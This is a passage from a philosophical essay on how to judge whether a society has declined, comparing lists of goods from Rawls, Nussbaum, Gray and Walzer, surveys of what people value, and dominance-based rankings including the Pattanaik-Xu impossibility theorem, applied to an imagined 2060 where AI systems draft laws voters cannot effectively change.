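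This problem matters less when comparing a democracy with its own past than when judging every country by one list, although ideas that came from a country's institutions may change when the institutions do. The problem affects the items on health and nourishment less, because people do not need to have lived in a democracy to see why they should have enough to eat.

### Brooks's third way

Sen thinks Rawls should recast his primary goods as capabilities, while Nussbaum wants her capabilities to be part of the overlapping consensus. Brooks proposes a combination in which Nussbaum's list replaces Rawls's primary goods.

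Brooks argues that Nussbaum's list suits this role better than Sen's approach, because its ten items are definite enough to ease Rawls's doubts about measuring capabilities and its thresholds resemble his guarantee of a minimum of primary goods. Rawls also feared that a theory of capabilities would amount to a comprehensive doctrine, but Brooks replies that Nussbaum's covers too little of life to be one. Nussbaum has written that her list could serve as an account of primary goods, though she thought that replacing Rawls's list would make his theory somewhat less simple.

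Brooks thinks the Catholic and Puritan objections keep the list out of the consensus. He would leave reproductive choice and leisure to public reason, in which citizens offer one another arguments that do not depend on any one doctrine. Catholics might eventually accept reproductive rights after hearing such arguments, but the matter should not be settled before the discussion begins.

Moving the list to the primary goods does not seem to solve this problem. Brooks himself says that primary goods must be compatible with every reasonable comprehensive doctrine. If Catholics cannot accept a right to reproductive choice as part of the consensus, they have the same reason to object to it as a primary good.

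His suggestion that Nussbaum could describe the items more thinly is more promising, but it would make the list less determinate. "Bodily integrity", with no mention of reproduction, might be acceptable to nearly everyone. If a government then banned contraception, Nussbaum's present wording would count this as a loss, but people using the thinner wording would first have to settle whether bodily integrity includes contraception, which is what they disagreed about originally.

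### Giving every doctrine equal weight

*Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities* (*Philosophies*, September 2025), by contrast, allows the contested principles. It calls a principle fundamental to a doctrine if its justification depends on no other principle. Respect for autonomous agency is fundamental for a Kantian, and producing the best outcomes is fundamental for a consequentialist. People can recognise which principles are fundamental to a doctrine they reject, much as an atheist can tell that belief in God is more basic to Christianity than fasting in Lent.

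Followers of different doctrines would use this knowledge to work out together what each capability requires, under two rules:

1. Anyone who adds a principle of a certain weight must let each of the others add one of equal weight.
2. If two principles contradict each other, one side must persuade the other to revise its principle, without coercion or deception, or both sides must withdraw them.

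The article tests this on the phrase "adequately nourished". A Kantian wants everyone to have enough food to act autonomously. A consequentialist who counts the exercise of practical reason among the best outcomes wants much the same, so both agree that people must be able to get enough food to exercise practical reason. But the example is too easy, because this consequentialist already values what the Kantian values. A hedonist would ask how much food prevents the misery of hunger, which could be a different amount.

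*Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities* also considers a woman who becomes pregnant because contraception failed. Her health is not in danger, but having a child would interfere with her plans. The life of the foetus and the woman's autonomy are both at stake, and the article suggests that adoption might preserve both. That could work if she objects only to raising a child, but not if she does not want to go through the pregnancy. The second rule does not help either, because "protect life" and "respect autonomy" are not logically contradictory. Both would stay on the list, with no guidance for cases where they cannot both be satisfied.

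When principles contradict each other, the second rule gives each side a veto. Suppose one party proposes that everyone is owed an effective vote, and another proposes that only the wise should rule. If neither can persuade the other, both principles must go, and political control loses its protection.

The article anticipates that parties may block each other in this way, and replies that people who expect to deal with one another repeatedly have good reason to compromise. One side may let the other have an important principle now in return for a similar favour later. But this bargain depends on each side continuing to need the other's cooperation, so it could easily become the sort of truce that Rawls wanted to improve on. The result would also depend on who took part and when, which makes it a poor basis for comparing distant dates. The article also acknowledges that people who do not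 organise their moral views into systems of principles could not take part at all.

### What a decline claim needs from agreement

Many of these difficulties arise because Rawls and Nussbaum want agreement about justice, including what governments owe people and may force them to do. A claim of decline can rest on less agreement. It may be enough that people with rival views each have their own reason to call a particular change a loss.

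Suppose a country's hospitals deteriorate and twice as many infants die each year. A Catholic will grieve for lives that God created, and a utilitarian for the happiness that the children and their parents have lost. A Kantian may think of the people these children would have become. The three may disagree about abortion and whether the state should tax people to pay for better hospitals. They can still agree, without accepting a list of ten items, that the country has become worse in this respect.

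Their reasons must concern the society, though, not just their own side. If a government stops subsidising two rival churches, both may complain, but each might be delighted if the other alone had lost its money. Their complaints coincide in the way the two groups' interests did during the truce. One test is whether people would still call the change a loss if it affected only their rivals.

People will agree less about the loss of political control in 2060 than about the infant deaths. A Kantian could regret that people no longer govern themselves, and some religious believers could regret that people have given up responsibility for their neighbours. A utilitarian would want to know whether the laws that AI systems draft make people less happy, or leave them unable to correct mistakes that will make them less happy. Someone who believes in rule by the wise may think things have improved.

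## Would people with different values accept the same thin list?

The Catholic, the Kantian and the utilitarian who all regretted the infant deaths belong to traditions that have argued with one another for generations. A list used to judge whether 2060 is worse than 2026 would have to be acceptable to people who are much further apart. To find out whether such a list is possible, philosophers have mostly considered what human beings could possibly value, though a few researchers have asked people directly.

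### Berlin's human horizon

Berlin (1998), in *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, held that the number of values a human being can pursue is finite, perhaps 26, 74 or 122. He thought that people with enough imagination can understand why someone pursues a value they do not share, because all human beings have some values in common. He denied that this made him a relativist, who would treat preferring kindness to concentration camps as similar to preferring coffee with milk.

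But being understandable is a low standard. Berlin found Nazi values detestable but did not think Nazis were insane. He could see how people who believed enough falsehoods, for example that some races are subhuman, might come to think Nazism was their only salvation. An observer who asked only whether a society's values were humanly intelligible would have no basis for criticizing Germany after 1933.

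Crowder (2017), in *The Philosophy of History*, separates two ideas that Berlin used at different times. The "human horizon" includes whatever people from other cultures can understand. The narrower "core" consists of values that all or most societies endorse. Human sacrifice falls within the horizon but arguably outside the core. A thin baseline would have to come from the core.

Berlin never settled what the core contains, though at various times he mentioned liberty, equality, justice and compassion. He also thought some values people now take for granted are recent, claiming that before the eighteenth century nobody could have accepted that a variety of opinions is good, and nobody gave heretics credit for sincerity. To a Catholic, he thought, a sincere Protestant was no better than someone who sincerely believed that twice two is seventeen. "Nobody" is too strong, since in the third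 century BC the Indian emperor Ashoka urged his subjects to honour one another's sects. But if Berlin is even roughly right, a list that included tolerance of different opinions would have had few supporters for most of history.

### Gray's universal evils

The political philosopher John Gray starts from Berlin's pluralism and expects less agreement about what is good. Bacon (2010) explains in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* that Gray thinks the virtues of Homer's heroes and those of the Sermon on the Mount belong to different ways of life, and that there is no neutral standpoint from which to rank them. Gray also thinks no single kind of regime is best everywhere. Rawls had used the term "modus vivendi" for a mere truce, but Gray thinks politics should aim for peaceful coexistence between rival ways of life.

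Even so, he does not accept every truce. He lists some universal evils that make a regime illegitimate:

- genocide
- institutionalised torture
- the suppression of minorities
- the humiliation of citizens
- the destruction of the environment
- religious persecution
- failure to meet basic human needs

Gray bases this list on shared experience rather than consensus. He argues that all human beings experience these evils in much the same way, whatever their ethical beliefs. Someone whose creed approves of torture will still suffer if tortured. This seems a better foundation than counting supporters, because these evils would still cause suffering even if a society stopped objecting to them.

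Gray's list rules out some societies but doesn't rank the rest. A liberal democracy could avoid all seven evils, and so could a monarchy that fed its people and left minorities alone. If the democracy turned into the monarchy, nobody could use the list to call the change a decline.

Bacon doubts that the list is as universal as it looks, because people who agree on a heading may disagree about what falls under it. Singapore allows people to believe and worship as they wish but forbids them to seek converts. Gray considers this a legitimate way of keeping the peace, but a believer whose faith commands preaching might call it persecution. People can also agree that humiliation is bad but disagree about whether a particular practice is humiliating. Gray had made much the same argument against liberals. He pointed out that European legislators and American judges both value freedom of expression,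 yet several European countries ban hate speech while American courts regularly strike down such bans.

Bacon supports this point with a dilemma from the literary theorist Stanley Fish. A standard like "Don't be cruel" may be too general to help when people disagree, but making it specific enough to help also makes it controversial. Fish adds that the views "everyone" rejects always have some supporters, whom the theorist then has to ignore or declare insane.

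The dilemma is overstated for some items. "Officials do not torture prisoners" has definite content, and people of almost any doctrine can accept it, even if they argue about borderline methods of interrogation. A baseline has to be acceptable from within rival value views, but not everyone has to agree to it. The dilemma is more serious for humiliation. Two observers of 2060 could both accept Gray's list and still disagree about whether elections that change little humiliate the voters or are just a harmless ceremony.

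### Can pluralism support a liberal standard?

Crowder thinks that pluralists can defend something more demanding than a list of evils. He counts Nussbaum among the pluralists who have described universal values more systematically than Berlin did. But he concedes that values shared across all times and places are too generic to support the case for a liberal society. Jonathan Riley, another interpreter of Berlin, derived a minimum set of human rights from the common horizon, including freedom from slavery and from arbitrary killing. Crowder points out that a society could respect these rights without being liberal at all.

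Crowder therefore adds two arguments, one of which appeals to circumstances. Justice and loyalty have no fixed ranking, but a judge in court has good reason to put justice first, while a parent at her child's football match has good reason to put loyalty first. Modern conditions may similarly favour liberty. Crowder cites the political scientist Christian Welzel, who argues that science and industry made it easier to meet material needs, and that people then began to prioritise freedom over security and autonomy over authority. The prosperous but illiberal states of East Asia do not seem to fit this account, but Welzel expects their prosperity to transform them.

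An observer could use this argument to give freedom more weight when judging rich modern societies. But the argument makes that weight depend on conditions, which may have changed again by 2060.

Crowder's other argument is from pluralism itself. If there are many basic values, he says, we should take the whole range seriously and downgrade a value only for good reason. We should then prefer institutions that let people pursue as many of these values as possible, and he thinks liberal institutions do this best. People in such a society must often choose between values that have no common measure. No tradition or ethical system can make the choice for them, because each ranks values in a way that is itself disputed. They need to be able to think for themselves, so Crowder gives personal autonomy a special place.

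This would help us judge decline. A society would have become worse in at least one respect if the range of values its members could pursue had shrunk for no good reason.

Matthew Moore rejects the inference, arguing in *Pluralism, Relativism, and Liberalism* (2009) that pluralism has no normative consequences by itself. Someone can accept that piety, military honour and liberty are all genuine values and still, without contradicting herself, want her country to devote itself to piety. Crowder needs the further premise that a society with many kinds of value is better than one with a great deal of a single kind. Plenty of people would accept this premise, but a consistent pluralist can refuse it.

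The range is also hard to measure. Baltzly (2014), in *Four Strikes for Pluralist Liberalism*, gives the example of chivalry. A life of courtly virtue may be a real way of flourishing, but it depends on a social hierarchy that liberal democracies lack, so someone who tried to live that way today would be constantly frustrated. A country that abolishes its aristocracy closes off this life but opens careers to people who could never have had them, so whether the range has grown or shrunk depends on how one counts.

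Baltzly also points out that many citizens are monists, who believe there is one best way to live. They cannot accept value pluralism as the foundation of their politics without giving up something central to their view. Bacon raises a similar problem for Gray, who regards the claims of universalist religions as illusions. Gray replies that people have led worthwhile lives on the basis of illusions. Bacon answers that they rarely did so while knowing their beliefs were illusory.

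People can accept a list without accepting Berlin's theory of value. A Calvinist who thinks that everything good comes from God can still want children to be healthy and neighbours to be friends. The monists' objection is a reason not to use pluralism as a premise, but it does not count against most of the items that could go on the list.

### Walzer in Prague

In late 1989 the American political theorist Michael Walzer watched television pictures of people marching through Prague. Some carried signs that read simply "Truth" or "Justice". He was largely unfamiliar with their culture and had never lived under anything like communist rule, but he knew at once what the signs meant and felt he could have carried one.

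Walzer (1994), in *Thick and Thin*, explains why this was so easy. The marchers wanted their leaders and newspapers to stop lying to them; they were not defending a theory of truth. They took justice to mean impartial enforcement of the law and an end to arbitrary arrests and privileges for the party elite. If they had gone on to design a health service, they would have drawn on their own history and not expected foreigners to copy the result.

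Walzer came to think that morality is "thick" from the beginning, meaning that it is part of a particular history, language and religion. He had once suggested that every culture starts with the same few principles and elaborates them differently. On his later view, people speak in "thin" terms only on special occasions, such as a confrontation with a tyrant. Outsiders then recognise something they also condemn, each for reasons from their own tradition. Erin Kelly, in *Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics*, compares this minimum to Rawls's overlapping consensus, since it is an overlap between conceptions of justice that each depend on local agreement.

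Walzer accepts writing the minimum down as a list, which he expects to consist mostly of prohibitions against murder, deceit, torture, oppression and tyranny. But whoever writes it will use the vocabulary of some particular morality. Americans and Europeans, for example, would probably write it as a list of rights. Esperanto was meant to be a neutral language but has the same problem, because it is much closer to European languages than to any others.

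He also thinks such a list cannot support a complete criticism of a society. When he criticises tyranny, he soon finds himself defending social democracy, which many other opponents of tyranny do not want. He does not think people could avoid this difficulty by agreeing only on rules for discussion, as Jürgen Habermas proposes, because rules that require free and equal speakers already contain a good deal of democratic morality.

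People seem to agree more easily about wrongs than about goals. Readers who know nothing about ancient Israel can see what the prophet Isaiah meant when he condemned "grinding the face of the poor". They would disagree much more about what treating the poor justly requires. This makes decline harder to judge, because many disputed cases involve the gradual loss of something good, with no outbreak of brutality.

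The people of 2060 might have honest newspapers, impartial courts and no party elite, which is everything the Prague marchers asked for with those two signs, and still have little say in how their society runs. The observer could call it tyranny when AI systems draft laws that voters cannot effectively change, but this is a broader idea of tyranny than the one that viewers all over the world understood in 1989.

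### Three ways to make a list thinner

More people will accept a thinner list, but they can use it to condemn fewer changes. How bad this trade-off is depends on how the drafter thins the list. For example, someone who believes in rule by the wise will reject Nussbaum's requirement that everyone should be able to participate effectively in the political choices that govern their lives. The drafter could respond in three ways.

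| Change to the item | Can a believer in rule by the wise accept the list? | Which changes would count as losses? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Yes | No loss of political influence |
| Lower the threshold: "Nobody lives in terror of the government" | Yes, if the wise rule gently | A reign of terror, but not 2060 |
| Make the wording vaguer: "Everyone has an appropriate say" | Yes, by holding that the appropriate say for most people is none | Whatever each reader thinks inappropriate |

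People who disagree about an item can reach agreement by deleting it or lowering its threshold, but the list then covers or requires less. Making the wording vaguer leaves the disagreement in place, as it did with bodily integrity and contraception. A short list of definite items with modest thresholds is therefore more useful than a long list of vague ones.

Some standards also have to be weakened more than others to win agreement. People with very different values can accept a strict standard for infant deaths, such as that the rate should never rise, but they can agree only on a much weaker one for political influence. A list that everyone accepted might therefore set strict standards for health and include almost nothing about politics.

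### Where the philosophers' lists overlap

Nussbaum, Rawls, Finnis and Fletcher drew up their lists for different purposes, so an item that appears on more than one list may depend less on any one theory.

| Good | Nussbaum | Rawls | Finnis | Fletcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship and association | Affiliation | Freedom of association | Sociability | Friendship |
| Self-respect | Its social conditions, under affiliation | Its social bases | No separate item | Self-respect |
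| Directing one's own life | Practical reason | Liberties for forming and revising a view of what is worthwhile | Practical reasonableness | Partly, through virtue and self-respect |
| Knowledge and thought | Senses, imagination and thought | Freedom of thought | Knowledge | Only through achievement or virtue |
| Life and health | Life; bodily health | Natural goods, left off the list | Life | None |
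| Play | Play | Leisure, as a possible addition | Play | None |
| Political influence | Control over one's environment | Political liberties | None | None |
| Property or income | Control over one's environment | Income and wealth | None | None |

Friendship comes closest to appearing on all four lists, but Rawls protects only the freedom to associate, which citizens could have without having any friends. Political influence appears on both lists that concern justice but on neither that concerns wellbeing, so anyone who wants to count its loss as a decline will find more support among people who think about justice than among those who think about wellbeing.

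Even a perfect match between the columns would be weak evidence that people in general agree, because all four authors are academic philosophers who write in English and have read many of the same books.

### UNESCO's inquiry of 1947

Nussbaum cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a case of agreement between people from different traditions. Some scholars have gone further and relied on an inquiry that UNESCO carried out while others were drafting the Declaration. Julian Huxley, UNESCO's first director-general, wanted to find the philosophical principles on which such a document could rest.

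The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018) describes the procedure. In March and April 1947, Huxley and the philosopher Jacques Havet sent 150 to 170 surveys to institutions, state organisations and prominent individuals. They enclosed a short history of rights declarations and a list of specific rights to consider. About 60 replied, or 35 to 40 per cent. A committee of experts met in Paris to evaluate the replies and sent its conclusions to the UN Commission on Human Rights in August.

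Most members of the commission had apparently never heard of the survey, and some were angry about it. In December they voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to distribute UNESCO's report to member states. They also left it out of the drafting. So whatever agreement the Declaration represents does not come from this inquiry.

The anthropologist Mark Goodale first heard of the survey in 2005, when a political theorist told him it had proved that the principles of human rights were present in all the world's cultures. In his *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale recounts how he traced this claim to a volume UNESCO published in 1949, which contained 30 of the replies. He and other researchers later found 22 more in the archives, along with refusals that gave substantial reasons. Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, declined because he thought the time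 for general resolutions about liberty was over. Many people on the left considered the rights of man a long-obsolete eighteenth-century idea. Herbert Read, a British poet and art historian quoted in the Courier, answered that discussing human rights was futile until somebody had dealt with the causes of sadism and aggression.

Goodale finds it implausible that the survey demonstrated universality, and the survey's design alone would justify that judgement. Huxley and Havet approached well-known thinkers and organisations, who could not represent the populations of their countries. They also supplied the list of rights, so anyone who replied started from UNESCO's headings. Huxley did invite the Indian writers Humayun Kabir and S. V. Puntambekar to broaden the inquiry beyond Europe. But according to *Table of Contents for Letters to the Contrary*, the replies about rights in a colonial world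 are the most significant challenge to the usual story of consensus.

The inquiry better supports a more modest claim. The philosopher Richard McKeon, rapporteur of the expert committee, argued in UNESCO's 1949 volume *Human Rights* that people can agree on what to do without first agreeing on philosophy. Sixty replies can show that this sometimes happens, but not how often it would happen among people Huxley never thought of writing to.

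### Asking poor and disadvantaged people

*Voices of the Poor*, a World Bank project published from 2000 onwards, drew on the views of more than 60,000 people in about 60 countries. Roughly two-thirds had taken part in earlier studies, which the team reviewed. The other 20,000 or so, in 23 countries, took part in new fieldwork in 1999. Researchers held open discussions in small groups and asked what people in that place meant by a good life and a bad one. They sorted the answers afterwards, whereas UNESCO had sent out its list in advance.

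Similar themes came up in very different places. People wanted enough to live on, a healthy body, good relations with family and neighbours, security, and freedom to choose and act. Many also spoke of peace of mind. All the main themes except security correspond fairly closely to something on Nussbaum's list. None of the four philosophers lists security as a separate item, perhaps because they rarely had to worry about losing their homes.

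This is better evidence than the UNESCO survey that people with different ways of life recognise the same goods, but the project covered only poor people, and its sample was not representative even of them. The researchers also chose the five or six headings, so a farmer who wants to be able to refuse a moneylender and a young woman who wants to refuse a husband may both appear under freedom of choice, even though each might disapprove of the other's wish.

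Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit tested Nussbaum's list more directly for their book *Disadvantage* (2007). They interviewed roughly a hundred people in Britain and Israel, some disadvantaged and others professionals who worked with disadvantaged people. The interviewees discussed the ten items and could propose others. Wolff and de-Shalit ended up with a longer list, which included being able to do good to others and being able to live within the law.

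The interviewees also identified the items they thought most important. The top six were life, bodily health, bodily integrity, affiliation, control over one's environment, and senses, imagination and thought. Play and relations with other species were not in this group, and they are also among the items that Claassen and Düwell's test of agency seemed to put at risk.

Control over one's environment is on the short list, but this may help the observer from 2026 less than it seems to, because Nussbaum puts political participation, property and work together under that heading. A single mother who ranks it highly may be thinking of her tenancy and her job, and may not care much about her vote. To learn how people rank political influence, a researcher would have to ask about it separately. Even then, a hundred interviews in two rich democracies would be a small basis for a claim about people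 in general, although long conversations let people change their minds, which questionnaires seldom do.

### Experiments and large surveys

Some researchers have tested philosophers' examples on non-philosophers. Finnis thought that nobody sensible would plug into Nozick's experience machine, and most people agree with him when they hear the usual version of the example. Dan Weijers (2014) found that 84 per cent of his participants would not plug in.

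Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the story by asking American students to imagine that they had been living in the machine all along, and whether they would like to leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay, and this rose to 87 per cent when he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail. If people cared most about contact with reality, far more would have wanted to leave. Part of the resistance to plugging in may therefore be a preference for the life one already has. The students were also asked only what they would choose, and a person might choose to stay while admitting that the real life would be better for her.

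Jonathan Phillips and colleagues (2011) had participants read about a woman who felt good nearly all the time. Participants were less willing to call her happy if she led a shallow celebrity life than if she was a devoted mother. So ordinary judgments of happiness seem to depend on more than how a person feels, as objective-list theorists would expect. But such surveys need to be read with caution, because participants who admired celebrities more than mothers might have answered the other way round.

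The largest recent survey is the Global Flourishing Study, which published its first main results in 2025. It questioned 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories and plans to follow them over several years. Its flourishing score is based on twelve questions, two for each of six areas: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, close relationships, and financial security. Indonesia had the highest average score and Japan the lowest, so the ranking does not simply follow income.

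These figures do not prove that 200,000 people accept the same six goods. Tyler VanderWeele, one of the study's directors, had selected the areas in earlier work partly because he thought nearly everyone wants them. Participants said how they were doing in each area, but not whether these were the right areas or how much friendship they would give up for more money. Japanese and Indonesian respondents may also use the 0-to-10 scale differently. None of the six areas is political, so the residents of the imagined 2060 could score very well.

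Governments have begun looking for a shared list of their own. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, UN members asked the secretary-general to appoint an expert group on measures that go beyond gross domestic product, the total value of what an economy produces. The group began work in 2025 and had to recommend a limited number of indicators that would apply to every country, in time for the General Assembly session ending in September 2026. Governments were then to hold talks. Several of those governments do not hold free elections and would have an obvious reason to prefer a list that covers health and income but omits political influence.

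## If a society gains on some items and loses on others, has it declined?

Health and political influence could move in opposite directions even if governments agreed on a list that included both. Something similar happened to wealth and survival in Britain during early industrialisation. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, notes that the death rate fell steadily between 1780 and 1820, while the working class grew little richer. Between 1820 and 1840 the working class grew slightly richer, but the death rate began to rise. Whether British workers were worse off in 1840 than in 1820 depends on how far a little more money makes up for a higher death rate, and a list that merely names both income and life does not settle that.

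A simplified version of the 2060 case raises the same problem. Suppose researchers score a society from 0 to 10 on health and on political control. Between the earlier and later dates, its health score rises from 6 to 9 and its political control score falls from 8 to 5.

### Dominance

One state of a society, $x$, dominates another, $y$, if it has at least as much of every listed item ($x_k \geq y_k$ for every $k$) and more of at least one ($x_k > y_k$ for some $k$). So (7, 8) dominates (6, 8), and a society that went from the first to the second would have declined. People could agree on this without agreeing how much health matters, as long as they thought it mattered at all.

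Neither (6, 8) nor (9, 5) dominates the other, because each has more of one item. Dominance produces what Sen calls a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of states and leaves others unranked. He thinks it is still useful for comparing the very rich with the very poor, or for judging a period in which everything got better or everything got worse.

Periods in which every item moves in the same direction become rarer as the list gets longer. If each of Nussbaum's ten items were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all ten would move in the same direction only about once in 500 cases. Real items are not independent, since poverty tends to damage health and education together, but a ten-item list will still often give a mixed result.

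Dominance also assumes that more of an item is always better. Food is good only up to a point, so if a list included calories, overeating would sometimes register as progress. Sen suggests that most cases like this involve means rather than things good in themselves. One can avoid the problem by listing what the means are for, such as being well nourished. It is less clear that this works for political control. Someone who believes in rule by the wise may think that a little popular influence is healthy and a lot is dangerous, and would not accept that (6, 9) is better than (6, 8).

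### Weighing health against control

To rank (6, 8) against (9, 5), someone has to decide how much each item matters. Let $w$ be the weight on health, between 0 and 1, and let control have the remaining weight. The overall score is

$$S = w \times \text{health} + (1 - w) \times \text{control}$$

If health has weight $w$ and control has weight $1 - w$, the earlier society scores $8 - 2w$ and the later one $5 + 4w$. The scores are equal when $w = 1/2$, so the society has declined if control deserves more weight than health, and improved if health deserves more.

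Few people could defend an exact weight. Sen proposes using a range of acceptable weights instead, and ranking two states only when every weight in the range gives the same ranking. He later called this the intersection approach.

| Weight on health | Earlier society (6, 8) | Later society (9, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| 0.4 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 6.8 | 7.4 |

Suppose people agree that the weight on health should be between 0.2 and 0.4. Every weight in that range makes the change a decline, so they can agree that the society has declined without settling on an exact number. If the acceptable range is 0.4 to 0.6, some weights make the change a decline and others an improvement, so the intersection approach gives no ranking. If any positive weight is acceptable, people can agree only on the comparisons that dominance already settles.

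These weights have meaning only relative to the scales. A gain of three points and a loss of three points look equal only because the researchers scored both items from 0 to 10. If they had scored health from 0 to 20, the gain would have been six points, which has the same effect as doubling the weight on health. A dispute about values can therefore be mistaken for a technical choice of units. Dominance avoids this problem because it depends only on which society has more of each item.

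Sen is not troubled by the gaps. "There is no great failure in the inability to babble", he writes. He thinks economists have often relied instead on a single figure, such as national income, that is precise but measures the wrong thing.

Sen distinguishes two sources for the range of weights. People can judge their own living standard by their own values, or a researcher can judge it by standards that are widely shared in the society. For *Poor Britain* (1985), Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley used questionnaires to ask British people which things they considered necessary, and the answers were fairly uniform. But a comparison between distant dates involves two societies, each with its own standards. If the earlier one cared more about control and the later one cares more about health, a researcher could find perfect agreement within each society and still not know which weights to use.

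### The Pattanaik and Xu theorem

In *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, the economists Pattanaik and Xu (2007) showed a conflict between two ideas that might seem reasonable together: using dominance wherever it applies, and otherwise respecting the priorities of the people concerned. They compared individuals and communities with different values, but two generations of one society can differ in the same way.

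Write $(x, i)$ for generation $i$ living with the scores $x$. Let $\succ$ mean "is better off than" and $\succeq$ mean "is at least as well off as". The theorem concerns four conditions:

1. Dominance. If $x$ dominates $y$, then $(x, i) \succeq (y, j)$, whichever generations $i$ and $j$ are.
2. Minimal relativism. At least one pair of states is ranked differently for different generations, so that $(x, i) \succ (y, i)$ but $(y, j) \succ (x, j)$.
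3. Continuity. If $(x, i) \succ (y, i)$, this remains true after a small enough reduction in $x$ or a small enough increase in $y$.
4. Transitivity. If $a \succeq b$ and $b \succeq c$, then $a \succeq c$.

No ranking can satisfy all four. To see why, suppose that the earlier generation counts a point of control as worth two points of health, and the later generation counts a point of health as worth two points of control. The contradiction then takes six steps:

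1. By its own priorities, the earlier generation is better off with (6, 8), which it values at 22, than it would be with (9, 5), which it values at 19. It would still be better off with (6, 8) than with the slightly improved (9.1, 5.1), which it values at 19.3.
2. Since (9.1, 5.1) dominates (9, 5), the earlier generation with (9.1, 5.1) would be at least as well off as the later generation with (9, 5).
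3. By transitivity, the earlier generation with (6, 8) is better off than the later generation with (9, 5). The society has declined.
4. By its own priorities, the later generation is better off with (9, 5), which it values at 23, than it would be with (6, 8), valued at 20, or with (6.1, 8.1), valued at 20.3.
5. Since (6.1, 8.1) dominates (6, 8), the later generation with (6.1, 8.1) would be at least as well off as the earlier generation with (6, 8).
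6. By transitivity, the later generation with (9, 5) is better off than the earlier generation with (6, 8). The society has improved.

In symbols, with $E$ for the earlier generation and $L$ for the later one, the ranking goes round in a circle:

$$((6,8),E) \succ ((9.1,5.1),E) \succeq ((9,5),L) \succ ((6.1,8.1),L) \succeq ((6,8),E)$$

The theorem shows that a single observer who accepts all four conditions has to conclude both that the society has declined and that it has improved. This is a worse problem than disagreement between two generations with different priorities, which is to be expected. Rougher measurement would not help much, because these two generations disagree so strongly that the same argument works in whole points, with (9, 6) in place of (9.1, 5.1) and (7, 8) in place of (6.1, 8.1).

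In *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions*, Pattanaik and Xu (2008) generalised the result to any choice that depends on a few core features when one option dominates, and on the context when none does. One of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Caspar Hare, is a buyer who judges cars by comfort and style. If one car is better in both respects, he prefers it. Otherwise, he gives more weight to comfort when comparing two Mercedes and more weight to style when comparing two Bentleys. His preferences sound sensible, but they cannot be both transitive and continuous.

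The 2008 paper also shows that transitivity is not always needed for the contradiction. Suppose somebody says that, because the earlier generation cared more about having a say, it was better off with (6, 8) than the later generation would be with the same scores. By continuity, the earlier generation would still have been better off with (5.9, 7.9) than the later generation with (6, 8). But (6, 8) dominates (5.9, 7.9), so the later generation would be at least as well off, which directly contradicts that judgment.

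### The parallel result for primary goods and capabilities

Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *Liberal Resourcism*, reach a similar result in the theory of justice. They use "resource" for anything that can contribute to a good life, including both Rawls's primary goods and Sen's capabilities. Many liberals want to compare people's resources without comparing their happiness, and want each person's own idea of a good life to determine which of two bundles would be better for that person. Dominance seems ideal for comparing different people because it needs no weights and so appears to favour nobody's priorities.

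The simplest version of their result does not require continuity. Suppose that the same bundle of resources makes any two people equally well off. In the example, the earlier generation is better off with (6, 8) than with (9, 5), and when both generations have (9, 5), they are equally well off. The later generation is better off with (9, 5) than with (6, 8), and when both have (6, 8), they are again equally well off. It follows that the earlier generation with (6, 8) is better off than itself with the same bundle, which is impossible.

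Tungodden and Vallentyne blame dominance, which they argue is less neutral than it looks. Suppose Ann has 100 oranges and one apple, while Ben has 99 oranges and no apples. Ann cares almost only about apples, and Ben almost only about oranges. Ann's bundle dominates Ben's because she has more of both fruits, but Ben has plenty of what he wants and Ann has hardly any of what she wants. Calling Ann better off means judging her by Ben's priorities. They conclude that liberals must reject the standard versions of Rawls's and Sen's approaches.

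This conclusion is too strong for Rawls's later view, which bases primary goods on citizens' needs rather than their individual plans. He can therefore deny that a citizen's priorities determine how well off that citizen is for purposes of justice, and the contradiction depends on that premise. But if he denies it, an official list that gave control more weight than health would imply that the later generation should swap (9, 5) for (6, 8), even though every member would object.

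### Comparing people with matching priorities

Tungodden and Vallentyne propose solving this by applying dominance only between people whose priorities are the same or have the same structure. For example, one person may count an orange as worth two apples, while another counts an apple as worth two oranges. Apples then play the same role for the first person as oranges do for the second, so the first with two apples and one orange is as well off as the second with one apple and two oranges.

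The two generations in the example have mirror-image priorities of this kind, so the rule can compare them. It treats (6, 8) for the earlier generation as equivalent to (8, 6) for the later one. The later generation values (8, 6) at 22 and the (9, 5) it actually has at 23, so by this rule the society has improved.

That result may be fair to both generations, but it should worry anyone who wants a baseline for decline. The later generation ranks higher because its priorities fit what it has. If the change that reduced political control also led people to care less about it, the rule would count their reduced concern in the society's favour.

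In most cases the rule would give no ranking, because few people have priorities that match so neatly. Tungodden and Vallentyne admit that their theory is radically incomplete, and they find no way of extending it that they consider promising.

In *Multidimensional Well-Being, Deprivation and Inequality*, Pattanaik and Xu (2024) consider another way of weakening dominance, which is to apply it only when comparing people who are very well off with people who are very badly off. A fall from general prosperity into famine would presumably still count as a decline, but a moderate fall in every item might not.

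*Non-parametric well-being comparisons* (Decancq and Nys 2018) offers a criterion for comparing people whose preferences differ. Roughly, Ann is better off than Ben if every situation she considers at least as good as her own is one he would consider better than his. Applied to the two generations, this criterion makes a fall from (6, 8) to (3, 3) a decline. Both items also go down in a fall from (6, 8) to (5, 7), but the criterion doesn't rank these two situations, because the earlier generation would consider (2, 10) just as good as (6, 8), while the later generation would consider it worse than (5, 7). So people who respect both generations' priorities in this way have to give up some claims of decline that seemed obvious.

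### Using the same weights for both generations

Another option is to apply one set of weights to both dates instead of using each generation's own, which removes the contradiction. An observer who gave control a weight of 0.6 at both dates could say without contradiction that the society had declined. But a list gives the residents of the later society no reason to accept that weight. Nussbaum's list has no weights because she rules out offsetting a loss on one item with a gain on another, and value pluralists doubt that any common measure exists from which to derive them.

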